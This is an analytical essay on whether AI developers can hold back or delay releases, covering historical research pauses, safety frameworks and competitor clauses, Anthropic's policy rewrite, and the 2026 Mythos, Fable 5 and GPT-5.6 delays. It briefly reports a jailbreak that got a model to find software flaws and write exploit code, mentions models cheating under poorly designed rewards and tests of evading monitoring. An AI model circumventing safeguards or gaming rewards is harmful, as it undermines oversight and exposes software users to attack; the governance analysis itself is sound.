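Having only a small number of research groups was not enough to secure restraint in 1939. It made an agreement easier to arrange, but it also meant that a single refusal, like the one from Paris, could destroy it. By mid-1940 physicists felt in much more danger. Ernest Lawrence of Berkeley told Breit that he would have opposed censorship only six months earlier, but that the country was now practically on a war footing. France had also fallen, so Breit needed the cooperation of American editors but not of Joliot-Curie.

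Journal control made it easier to see whether physicists were complying. In 1939 each group had to trust the others. Under Breit's system, a physicist who held back a paper could assume that rivals' papers were going to the same committee. The promise to print papers later with their original dates also made waiting less damaging to careers, especially for young scientists who needed to establish a reputation. Szilard had earlier suggested extra pay for young scientists.

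A time limit seems helpful but not essential. Flu researchers found it easy to agree to a 60-day pause, which ended up lasting a year. But the wartime physicists accepted a delay with no fixed end, and Adamala and colleagues asked for one that might be permanent.

All these cases concern research, and most ended before anyone had a product to sell. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the research group AI Impacts looked for cases with larger rewards, where someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back because of harms that would mostly fall on others. Its summary of the first three cases, *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* (2023), covers nuclear power, attempts to cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers.

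These cases count against a simple version of the conditions, because they show that restraint can last a long time while costing society a great deal. Many companies and countries can build nuclear plants, yet some governments have blocked them for decades at a cost of tens of billions of dollars a year. Cooling the planet might cost $1–10 billion a year and bring benefits of $1–10 trillion, but opposition from climate scientists and activists has stopped even small experiments.

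Whoever makes the decision may still lose little by holding back. A drug company would not have kept most of the value of a COVID vaccine that arrived a month earlier, and no government would collect all the benefits of a cooler planet. AI Impacts considers this the biggest reason to doubt that its cases show people resisting a strong temptation. Regulators who decide on such projects also take the blame if something goes wrong and get little credit if it goes well, which pushes them towards caution.

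The cases also show that restraint can outlast the reasons for it. Opponents of cooling experiments say that nobody has shown the method to be safe, but their opposition prevents the research that could show it. The taboo on studying the method was also fragile. After the editor of a major climate journal broke it, the number of papers rose more than twentyfold in two years. Restraint that lasts is not necessarily right, and AI Impacts thinks much nuclear regulation is a serious mistake. The project's cases were chosen because people resisted the technologies, so they cannot be used to estimate how often resistance fails.

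### Do AI developers meet these conditions?

Only a few companies can train the most capable models, so they could conceivably agree to delay a release. But thousands of programmers could build something like OpenClaw on top of other companies' models, and that is too many people to persuade to follow a rule about agent software. A rule about the underlying models would need far fewer people to comply, though it would not affect models whose weights are already public.

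AI developers have a less clear picture of the danger than biologists have of mirror life. Even Hubinger and Coxon, who both fear extinction, disagreed about Anthropic's conduct, and they were discussing far more powerful systems than the agents now on sale. The harms from current agents are mostly leaked data, unwanted messages and security breaches, which developers can plausibly hope to fix after release. People tend to agree on restraint when they expect a catastrophe, and most of these releases do not seem likely to cause one.

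The biggest difference between biology and AI is who controls what researchers need. A biologist needs grants and wants to publish, so the NIH or a journal can enforce a norm. An AI company gets money from investors and customers, who often want the product sooner, and it can announce a launch on its own website. OpenAI was closer to the biologist's position in 2019, when it delayed the full release of GPT-2, a language model it was not selling. Today, app stores, cloud providers and large websites can obstruct an AI developer. Amazon used this power against Muse, but only after the launch.

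Meta's delay of Muse and OpenAI's delay of Astra show that a limited delay is feasible. The cost to the company is harder to limit, because AI companies expect to keep much of the value they create, whereas a government that cooled the planet would not. Breit could protect a physicist's claim to a discovery by recording its date. A similar record might help AI researchers who mainly want credit, but it would not win back customers who had signed up with a rival.

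Rivals can see when a company puts an agent on public sale, so an agreement not to release before a certain date would be fairly easy to check. A secret breach of a research pause is hard to detect because, as AI Impacts points out, outsiders may struggle to tell a data centre that is training a dangerous model from one that is updating a search engine. Checking an agreement to test properly before release would require companies to let outsiders see the tests.

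## Do AI companies' promises to hold back survive competition?

AI companies have made most of their promises of restraint in safety frameworks. Each company writes its own framework, judges its own compliance, and can change the framework. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frameworks for catastrophic risks, but Anthropic addresses those requirements partly in a separate document and describes its main policy as voluntary.

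A framework links a capability threshold to a required safeguard, and the company promises not to proceed until the safeguard is in place. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model without strong safeguards against misuse. A model that could help an expert create a new threat as dangerous as the worst known pathogens counts as "Critical", and OpenAI promises to halt development until it knows which safeguards would be enough. OpenAI's leaders can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice.

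Most agent releases fall outside these promises, so a company could keep them all and still release an agent too early. OpenAI's framework covers severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An agent that leaks photographs or sends unwanted messages does far less harm than that. The April 2025 version listed a model's ability to act for long periods without human direction as a subject for further research and set no threshold for it.

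Within their scope, frameworks can delay a launch. In February 2025 Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei, the chief executive, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet might help people make biological weapons. The model was about to launch, rivals were rushing to release their own, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He ordered more tests anyway, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg. After almost a week the testers decided the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. Amodei called the decision painful, but a week's delay is a fairly weak test of whether a company will keep its promises under competition.

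### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's 2025 framework has a competitor clause, a term that makes a safeguard depend on what rival developers do. In OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the announcement that came with it, the company wrote that it "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would have to meet four conditions:

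- rigorously confirm that this has happened;
- judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- publicly acknowledge the change;
- keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

A rival's earlier launch or better product does not trigger the clause, so OpenAI cannot use it to justify cutting tests short to keep up. The reasoning behind the clause is also reasonable, because OpenAI's safeguards prevent less harm if people can already get dangerous help from another company's model.

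But the requirement to stay "more protective" is weak. Suppose OpenAI blocks 95% of dangerous requests and a careless rival blocks 20%. OpenAI could drop to 30% and still be more protective. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI itself judges whether that condition is met. If every large developer had the same clause, they could all lower their safeguards to just above those of the least careful one.

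It is unclear whether OpenAI has ever used the clause, or whether the company's current rules include it. Any use should be easy to spot, because OpenAI promised to announce it.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, each a set of safeguards for models of a certain capability. The version in force in May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), still committed the company "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures to keep the risk acceptable. In effect, Anthropic promised to pause if the safeguards were not ready.

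Anthropic's promise always had exceptions. The 2023 version allowed the company to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a catastrophe was imminent. From October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its required safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the risk and press the US government to regulate.

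Anthropic also loosened some details of its policy, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to up to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to run frequent tests at the expense of better ones. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models at the level below. In May 2025 it decided that its third security level did not have to protect against sophisticated insiders, and that same month it applied the level to a model for the first time. Anthropic gave a sensible reason for each change, but a company is not tightly bound by a standard it can revise in the month the standard first takes effect.

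In February 2026, Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy. It separated what it would do regardless of its rivals from what it thought every developer should do, and said it could not commit to the second list unilaterally. The old policy required it to pause whenever its safeguards fell short, even if no other developer paused. Anthropic now argues that this could make the world less safe. If one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the others. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen.

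In a post about the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) gave more practical reasons. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not good enough to show that the risk was high. Laboratory trials might have settled the question, but more powerful models were out before the trials finished. That left Anthropic with a weak case for persuading governments or other companies to act. Some of the safeguards it had in mind for later levels might also be impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND describes security against the most capable state attackers as "currently not possible".

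The old rule had also given Anthropic an incentive to set weak standards. The company had left its fourth and fifth safety levels largely undefined, planning to define them as models approached them. By 2026, the easiest way to keep the promise would have been to give those levels weak requirements. Anthropic says it thought this would betray the policy's spirit and chose to change the promise openly instead.

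For the most advanced systems, there is a large gap between what Anthropic recommends for all developers and what it plans to do itself. For AI that could automate AI research, it thinks every developer should be able to argue strongly that neither well-funded attackers nor any insider, including the chief executive, could steal and misuse the model. Anthropic itself plans to complete ambitious research projects on security, keep and analyse logs of all critical development work, and publish what it finds. Most of this plan is a commitment to try, whereas the recommendation is a standard developers would have to meet before going ahead.

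### What Anthropic still promises about its rivals

Anthropic kept some promises to delay, but made them depend on its competitors. They are in Appendix A of the policy, and version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July 2026, has these terms:

| Scenario | When it applies | What Anthropic commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in the lead | It has developed, or will imminently develop, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, until and unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
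| Competitors have strong safety measures | It has strong evidence that all competitors who have such a model, or soon will, can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained | Meet or exceed those competitors' overall risk reduction, as far as it can tell, and delay development and deployment as needed until it does |
| General upleveling | It has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could match at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it, but not necessarily delay |

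The table leaves out the situation that matters most in a race, where a rival is close behind and has weak safeguards. Anthropic then has no lead and its competitors are not all safe, so it has made no commitment to delay. A single careless developer is enough to void the promise that applies when competitors are careful. Conditional promises can still help if a developer will wait when it trusts its rival to wait, as in some of the race models. But Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which scenario applies.

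In the uncovered case, Anthropic relies on reporting and approval requirements. If it judges that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because rivals would pose that risk anyway, it must publish an analysis of the competition and of its own efforts to get governments to act. If that argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body set up to oversee the company, must approve the report. Anthropic also says it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases the appendix does not cover.

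The two promises to delay apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those past Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses it if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress reaches twice its fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much to it, plausibly in part because of automation, and looks likely to accelerate further.

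Anthropic may soon have to decide this. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November the evaluator METR estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the increase to AI. METR's comparison differs from the one in Anthropic's policy because it covers one kind of task and uses a different starting point, but the two are similar enough that the policy's exact wording matters. In July Anthropic revised that wording to clarify that steady progress would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

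### Was it right to drop the old promise?

Some people who had relied on the old policy felt misled. In *responsible scaling policy v3*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant recalled that in years of conversations, Anthropic employees had said the policy might change as the company learned more, but never that it depended on other companies adopting similar policies. The participant thought Anthropic could have written that condition into the policy from the start if it had meant it. The complaint is mostly fair. The competitor exit of 2024 gave some warning, but it was an exception for unusual circumstances, which is very different from making the whole policy conditional.

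In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the AI governance research centre GovAI, Williams and Freund partly defend the change. They think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They also value the new public risk reports, though these still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. They worry most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without offering anything in return.

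The defence is persuasive if Anthropic would have broken the promise. But an unconditional promise to pause is most valuable when keeping it hurts the company, and Anthropic withdrew this one before that happened, so nobody can now find out whether it would have held. By withdrawing it, Anthropic also told competitors in advance that it would not stop just because its safeguards fell short, which removed one possible reason for them to slow down.

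Other companies had already left themselves room. The table covers the frameworks that Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published in 2025.

| Company | When it would hold back | How competition could weaken the promise |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | A model reaches a "critical capability level" without adequate safeguards | The company said that its adoption of the rules might depend on whether others adopted similar ones |
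| Meta | In the most serious case, a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe | Once a rival releases a similar model, Meta's is no longer unique |
| xAI | A model exceeds a set failure rate on chosen tests | xAI chooses the tests and the limits, and can relax them to keep up |

Competition can also spread good promises. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks within months of Anthropic's first one. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had persuaded them to join. Amodei says those companies nearly always became more interested in a practice after a few recruits mentioned it. He calls this a "race to the top", and admits that it works best for a company in the lead, which also speeds up everyone else. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier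 Essay*, replies that the standard Anthropic is racing towards is still far too low. The early spread of frameworks supports Amodei, but those promises required little of the companies when their models were far from the frameworks' thresholds.

### The proposals of September 2026

On 12 September 2026 Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face could have done catastrophic damage had they been more capable. He proposed three steps:

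- each leading company gives outside evaluators continuing access, similar to an employee's;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress;
- democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to taking in evaluators. Amodei wrote that some forms of coordination among companies were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts deals between rivals. Altman backed a slower pace the same month, and OpenAI also promised to take in evaluators. By then, OpenAI had already paused some of its training over security.

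The US government's response was gentler. On 29 September, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord included Meta and xAI, which had taken little part in the talk of slowing down, but it set no limit on any company's pace.

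### What the companies had done by December

The promise about evaluators went furthest. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had given six METR employees office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish its findings without prior approval, apart from limited redactions of material such as customer data and model design. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. These arrangements go beyond Anthropic's own policy, which requires outside review only in certain cases.

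METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, so the arrangement began before Amodei's essay. In its first large report under this close access, METR could publish its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it might help other developers. In a German version of the report on uncutnews.ch, *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, METR says that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal. Competition limited outside checking even though Anthropic had invited it. Still, the report's finding that Anthropic was speeding up was unwelcome enough to suggest that METR was not simply repeating what its host wanted to hear.

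On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would also delay the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what people intend. He called six weeks substantial because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using any new frontier model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use the model for safety research during that time.

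Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* is sceptical of Anthropic's delay. Nobody outside the company had seen the original November date, and Anthropic alone will decide when its safety work is good enough to start. The company mentioned a delay of more than a month in its October share prospectus, weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure. Tech Trenches concedes that this makes the delay more believable, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk. Embedded evaluators could also check the dates, if Anthropic let them publish their findings.

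The stronger objection is that Anthropic kept releasing products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It did hold some newer models back from general release until its filters against misuse improved. But the slowdown applied mostly to future training and internal use, so it cost the company little in current sales. Investors did not seem worried. The shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although index funds had to buy them that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret.

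Agreement between companies had not gone beyond what to measure. In November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published figures for the company's pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and a lower loss means better predictions. Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman said he hoped the field could agree on such limits, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. Publishing the figures had the drawback of showing competitors where OpenAI stood.

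Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. It misses everything a model learns in the second stage, reinforcement learning, when it practises tasks such as writing code. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his comparison of older OpenAI models:

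| Model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Overall capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which is more capable. Kaplan also warned that companies could manipulate the measure, and that a cap on pretraining might push them towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can teach a model to cheat. He would combine several checks, including tests of finished models, tests of whether they can evade monitoring, resident auditors, and a wait before a company uses a new model to build its successor.

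Kaplan's objection is technically strong, but it is also convenient, because a company that has agreed only to keep discussing measures has not agreed to stop at any point. By early December both companies had disclosed information that competitors could use, which is more than most rivals do, but neither was bound by a shared limit.

Any such limit would also need a way to catch cheating. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and publish how much goes to making models more capable. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20% under a slowdown, and serving customers takes up 51%. They argue that basic logging would not be enough, because a real slowdown would give companies a strong reason to disguise forbidden research. They think tougher audits could hold the error to about 6%. Such a scheme would verify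 a slowdown in research, but it would not delay the public release of an agent that a company had already built. The company would also have more computing power to run that agent for customers, because less would go to research.

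## What happened when powerful models were withheld or delayed?

In 2019 OpenAI tried keeping a finished model, GPT-2, from most of the public. In 2026 Anthropic held back a model that it thought hackers would misuse. The US government later forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to delay another.

### GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI published a small version of its language model GPT-2 but withheld the full one because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk. GPT-2 was trained to predict the next word in a text and could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, but it was not an agent and could do nothing except write.

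The February version had 124 million parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. OpenAI released a version with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the experiment, the gaps between releases gave OpenAI time to study the risks and benefits as the models grew.

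In November OpenAI described what it had learned. Cornell researchers had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public, so releasing the full model seemed to add little danger. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute found that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but OpenAI had said in August that a working system would probably need at least 99.9%.

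OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" of GPT-2. This could mean that the staged release had worked, that the model was never very dangerous, or that nobody had noticed the misuse. The second seems most likely, since anyone could already download the August version, which was almost as convincing as the full model.

Many AI researchers thought OpenAI wanted attention. VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, the creator of a popular AI programming library, was among those who called the decision a publicity stunt. People working on AI policy were more favourable, according to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. They liked the attempt to develop norms for publishing risky research, even if this model was not especially risky.

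Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2*, took OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 seriously but could not decide whether it was right. He estimated that another organisation would need at least a couple of months and about $100,000 to build a copy. The delay would give people some time to prepare. The cost would stop small organisations but not a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign.

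In August 2019, OpenAI was still withholding the full-size GPT-2. It had by then spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, though none had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, had said in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he would publish his copy on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and other researchers. Then Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University with no experience of language models, built a copy using about $50,000 of computing and published it before OpenAI released the original. *OpenGPT-2*, which they wrote with colleagues, argued that so many people could do the same that withholding the model would not prevent misuse, and that defenders needed such models to detect fake text.

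Sharing reasons persuaded Leahy, but one group that disagreed was enough to end the restriction. This is close to the situation Bostrom and colleagues describe in their work on the unilateralist's curse. OpenAI's example did influence some organisations. Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, and the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington held back the larger versions of a similar model.

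### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it said could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. Of the flaws it discovered, the model found nearly all without human guidance, and it worked out how to exploit many of them on its own.

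Anthropic said it did not plan to make Mythos Preview generally available. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. It offered them up to $100 million in free use. This was meant to let defenders repair their software before other developers had equally capable models, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Anthropic also planned to test new safeguards on a less dangerous model before selling anything as capable as Mythos to the public.

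On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing. They were based in more than 15 countries, and many worked in power, water or healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards, which neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built.

One week later, Anthropic publicly released Claude Fable 5, a model in the same class as Mythos Preview, with safeguards it considered strong enough. Axios pointed out that less than three months earlier, the company had considered no existing safeguards sufficient.

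The two statements are hard to reconcile, but they may not contradict each other. On 2 June Anthropic had said that it was difficult to make safeguards both strong and precise, because the same request can come from a hacker or from someone repairing a program. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave up much of the precision and deliberately blocked many harmless requests so that fewer harmful ones would get through. It had also doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before launch. Even so, Anthropic launched Fable 5 just a week after writing that nobody had the necessary safeguards, which gave outsiders little chance to check what had changed.

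### The government shuts off Fable 5

On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government used its export control powers to order Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards. The order applied both inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

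The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and write code showing how to exploit one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model the company tested could write the same code, including its small Haiku 4.5 and models from OpenAI and the Chinese company Moonshot.

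If Anthropic's tests were sound, the Amazon report was weak evidence that Fable 5 had made hackers more dangerous. But the tests do not rule out a worse jailbreak that nobody had found yet. Anthropic expects people to eventually find jailbreaks that unlock a wide range of harmful abilities, because it thinks no developer can currently prevent them entirely.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) objected mainly to the process. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and officials had described their evidence only verbally. Government experts had helped test the safeguards before launch. Anthropic warned that withdrawing a model over one narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments" if the same standard applied to everyone. But it agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases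 through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts.

Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocked ordinary programming requests more often. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. On 26 June the government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after being unavailable for 19 days. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the result a fragile truce.

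### OpenAI delays GPT-5.6 at the government's request

Later that month, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before release. Its source said the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" ability. OpenAI was already working with the government on the launch before the Fable 5 order, so that order cannot be the only reason it cooperated. But OpenAI had just seen its rival's best product shut off, which gave it good reason to agree.

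The limited release began on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports that about 20 government-approved companies got access. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), named after the model's most capable version, says only that OpenAI had shared the companies' names with the government. OpenAI objected to such a process becoming the "long-term default", arguing that it kept the best tools from users, cyber defenders and partners abroad, but accepted a short delay as the best route to a wider release.

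CAISI did additional testing, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) then reported that the administration had approved the release. A White House official disputed this, saying that OpenAI needed no permission and that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, which was 13 days after the limited preview began.

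OpenAI used the preview partly to learn whether its safeguards got in the way of legitimate work. The benefit to the government is less clear, since Axios mentions more tests and meetings but no faults that they uncovered.

### What did the delays buy?

Glasswing produced the clearest benefits. Anthropic's update *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company's partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with a weaker Claude model. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Companies like these can fix their own code, so even a few weeks' head start was useful.

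Volunteers maintain much of the world's open source software, and repairs there have been slower. The figures on Anthropic's public dashboard cover flaws found by Mythos Preview and other Claude models up to 2 November:

| Stage | Number of flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
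| Known to be fixed | 629 |

Maintainers had fixed 629 of the flaws that Anthropic (2026) had reported, or about 12%. Even if all of those repairs had come since April, a rate of about 90 a month, the remaining reports would take another four years to clear. The real wait should be shorter, since Anthropic does not hear about every repair. But by May, some maintainers had already asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

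Schneier (2026) complained in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that almost none of the flaws had been fixed and that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold them, because describing an unrepaired flaw helps attackers. It publishes a coded fingerprint of each finding so that others can check its claims once the full details are safe to reveal. The slow repairs are a more serious problem. VulnCheck, a security company, found 18 flaws that someone had fixed before Anthropic reported them. If other people could find those flaws independently, attackers could probably find some of the flaws still in Anthropic's queue.

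A patch also helps only the people who install it, and attackers can learn from a published patch what to look for. In a test reported by Axios, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an attack on an already public Windows flaw. Users who wait a month to update would have little protection against a hacker with such a model.

Access to the most powerful model may not have been the main constraint on repairs. In three weeks, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, which was publicly available, fixed more than 2,100 flaws in their own software, over three times the number of open source repairs Anthropic knew about by November. The comparison is rough, since companies can change their own code without persuading a volunteer, and Anthropic did not say how serious the 2,100 flaws were. Still, it suggests that more money and staff for open source repairs would have made the delay more useful.

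Other developers caught up fairly quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic expected many companies to have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months. But on 26 June, 80 days after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a test of how well models write attacks. The public could use Sol 13 days later.

ExploitBench is only one test, and OpenAI ran the comparison itself. In OpenAI's trials against the Chromium and Firefox browsers, Sol found flaws and some components of an attack but did not build a complete working attack by itself. OpenAI also released Sol with safeguards. So hackers did not simply gain Mythos Preview's abilities after three months, but Anthropic could no longer keep such abilities off the market by withholding its own model.

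There is no comparably clear date for open-weight models, which matter more because anyone can remove their safeguards. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 reproduced the findings in the Amazon report, but Anthropic described those findings as routine security work that many models could do. Reproducing them does not show that Kimi had caught up with Mythos Preview at finding difficult flaws.

### Caution, marketing or cost?

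The suspicion of publicity-seeking returned in 2026. *Behold Mythos!*, a newsletter article about the launch of Fable 5, mentions observers who thought Anthropic emphasized safety to persuade the market that its models were powerful.

But the abilities were real. The British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated cyberattacks, and Mozilla had actual flaws to repair. This doesn't settle Anthropic's motive, since a company can advertise a real danger, but the charge would be more damaging if Anthropic had invented the danger.

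Cost may also have influenced the decision. After their free credits ran out, Glasswing partners were to pay $25 for each million tokens, or pieces of text, that they sent to Mythos Preview and $125 for each million it produced. Two months later, Fable 5 cost $10 and $50. If Mythos Preview was expensive to run, Anthropic might have struggled to offer it to everyone in April, and would have given up less by restricting it than it appeared to.

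Cost does not explain the restrictions that remain. By November Anthropic was selling Fable 5.2 to anyone, while limiting Claude Mythos 5.2 to vetted security teams and biology researchers. The two are the same underlying model, so they should cost about the same to run. They differ in their safeguards, which suggests that Anthropic is worried about misuse. Anthropic also charges for the restricted version, at $8 and $40 per million tokens, so restricted access brings in revenue too.

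Publicity is an even weaker explanation for the delay of GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had not wanted.

### Which rules can delay a release?

President Trump signed an order on AI security on 2 June, ten days before the government shut off Fable 5. It set up a voluntary system for developers to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before release, and it ruled out any mandatory licence or approval. By December 2026 the government had not published the testing framework meant to explain how this would work. Developers therefore cannot know in advance which test results would lead officials to ask for a delay.

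| Rule | Can it delay a release? | Does it cover open source agents? |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2 June 2026 | Only if the developer agrees | Only if their developers volunteer |
| Agreements with CAISI | Only if the developer waits for the results | Only if their developers volunteer |
| US export controls | Yes, and they can force a withdrawal | Generally not once the code is public |
| California's SB 53 | No, it requires disclosure | No |
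| New York's RAISE Act | No, it requires disclosure from January 2027 | No |
| EU AI Act | Yes, if the European Commission intervenes | Mostly not, though it covers the most powerful models they use |

CAISI tests models under voluntary agreements with developers and cannot block a launch. Anthropic and OpenAI have had such agreements since 2024. After the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic promised to give government testers earlier access to its models and their safeguards, and to assign staff to help them. Testing doesn't have to delay a launch if it starts early enough, but it gives officials a chance to ask for a delay.

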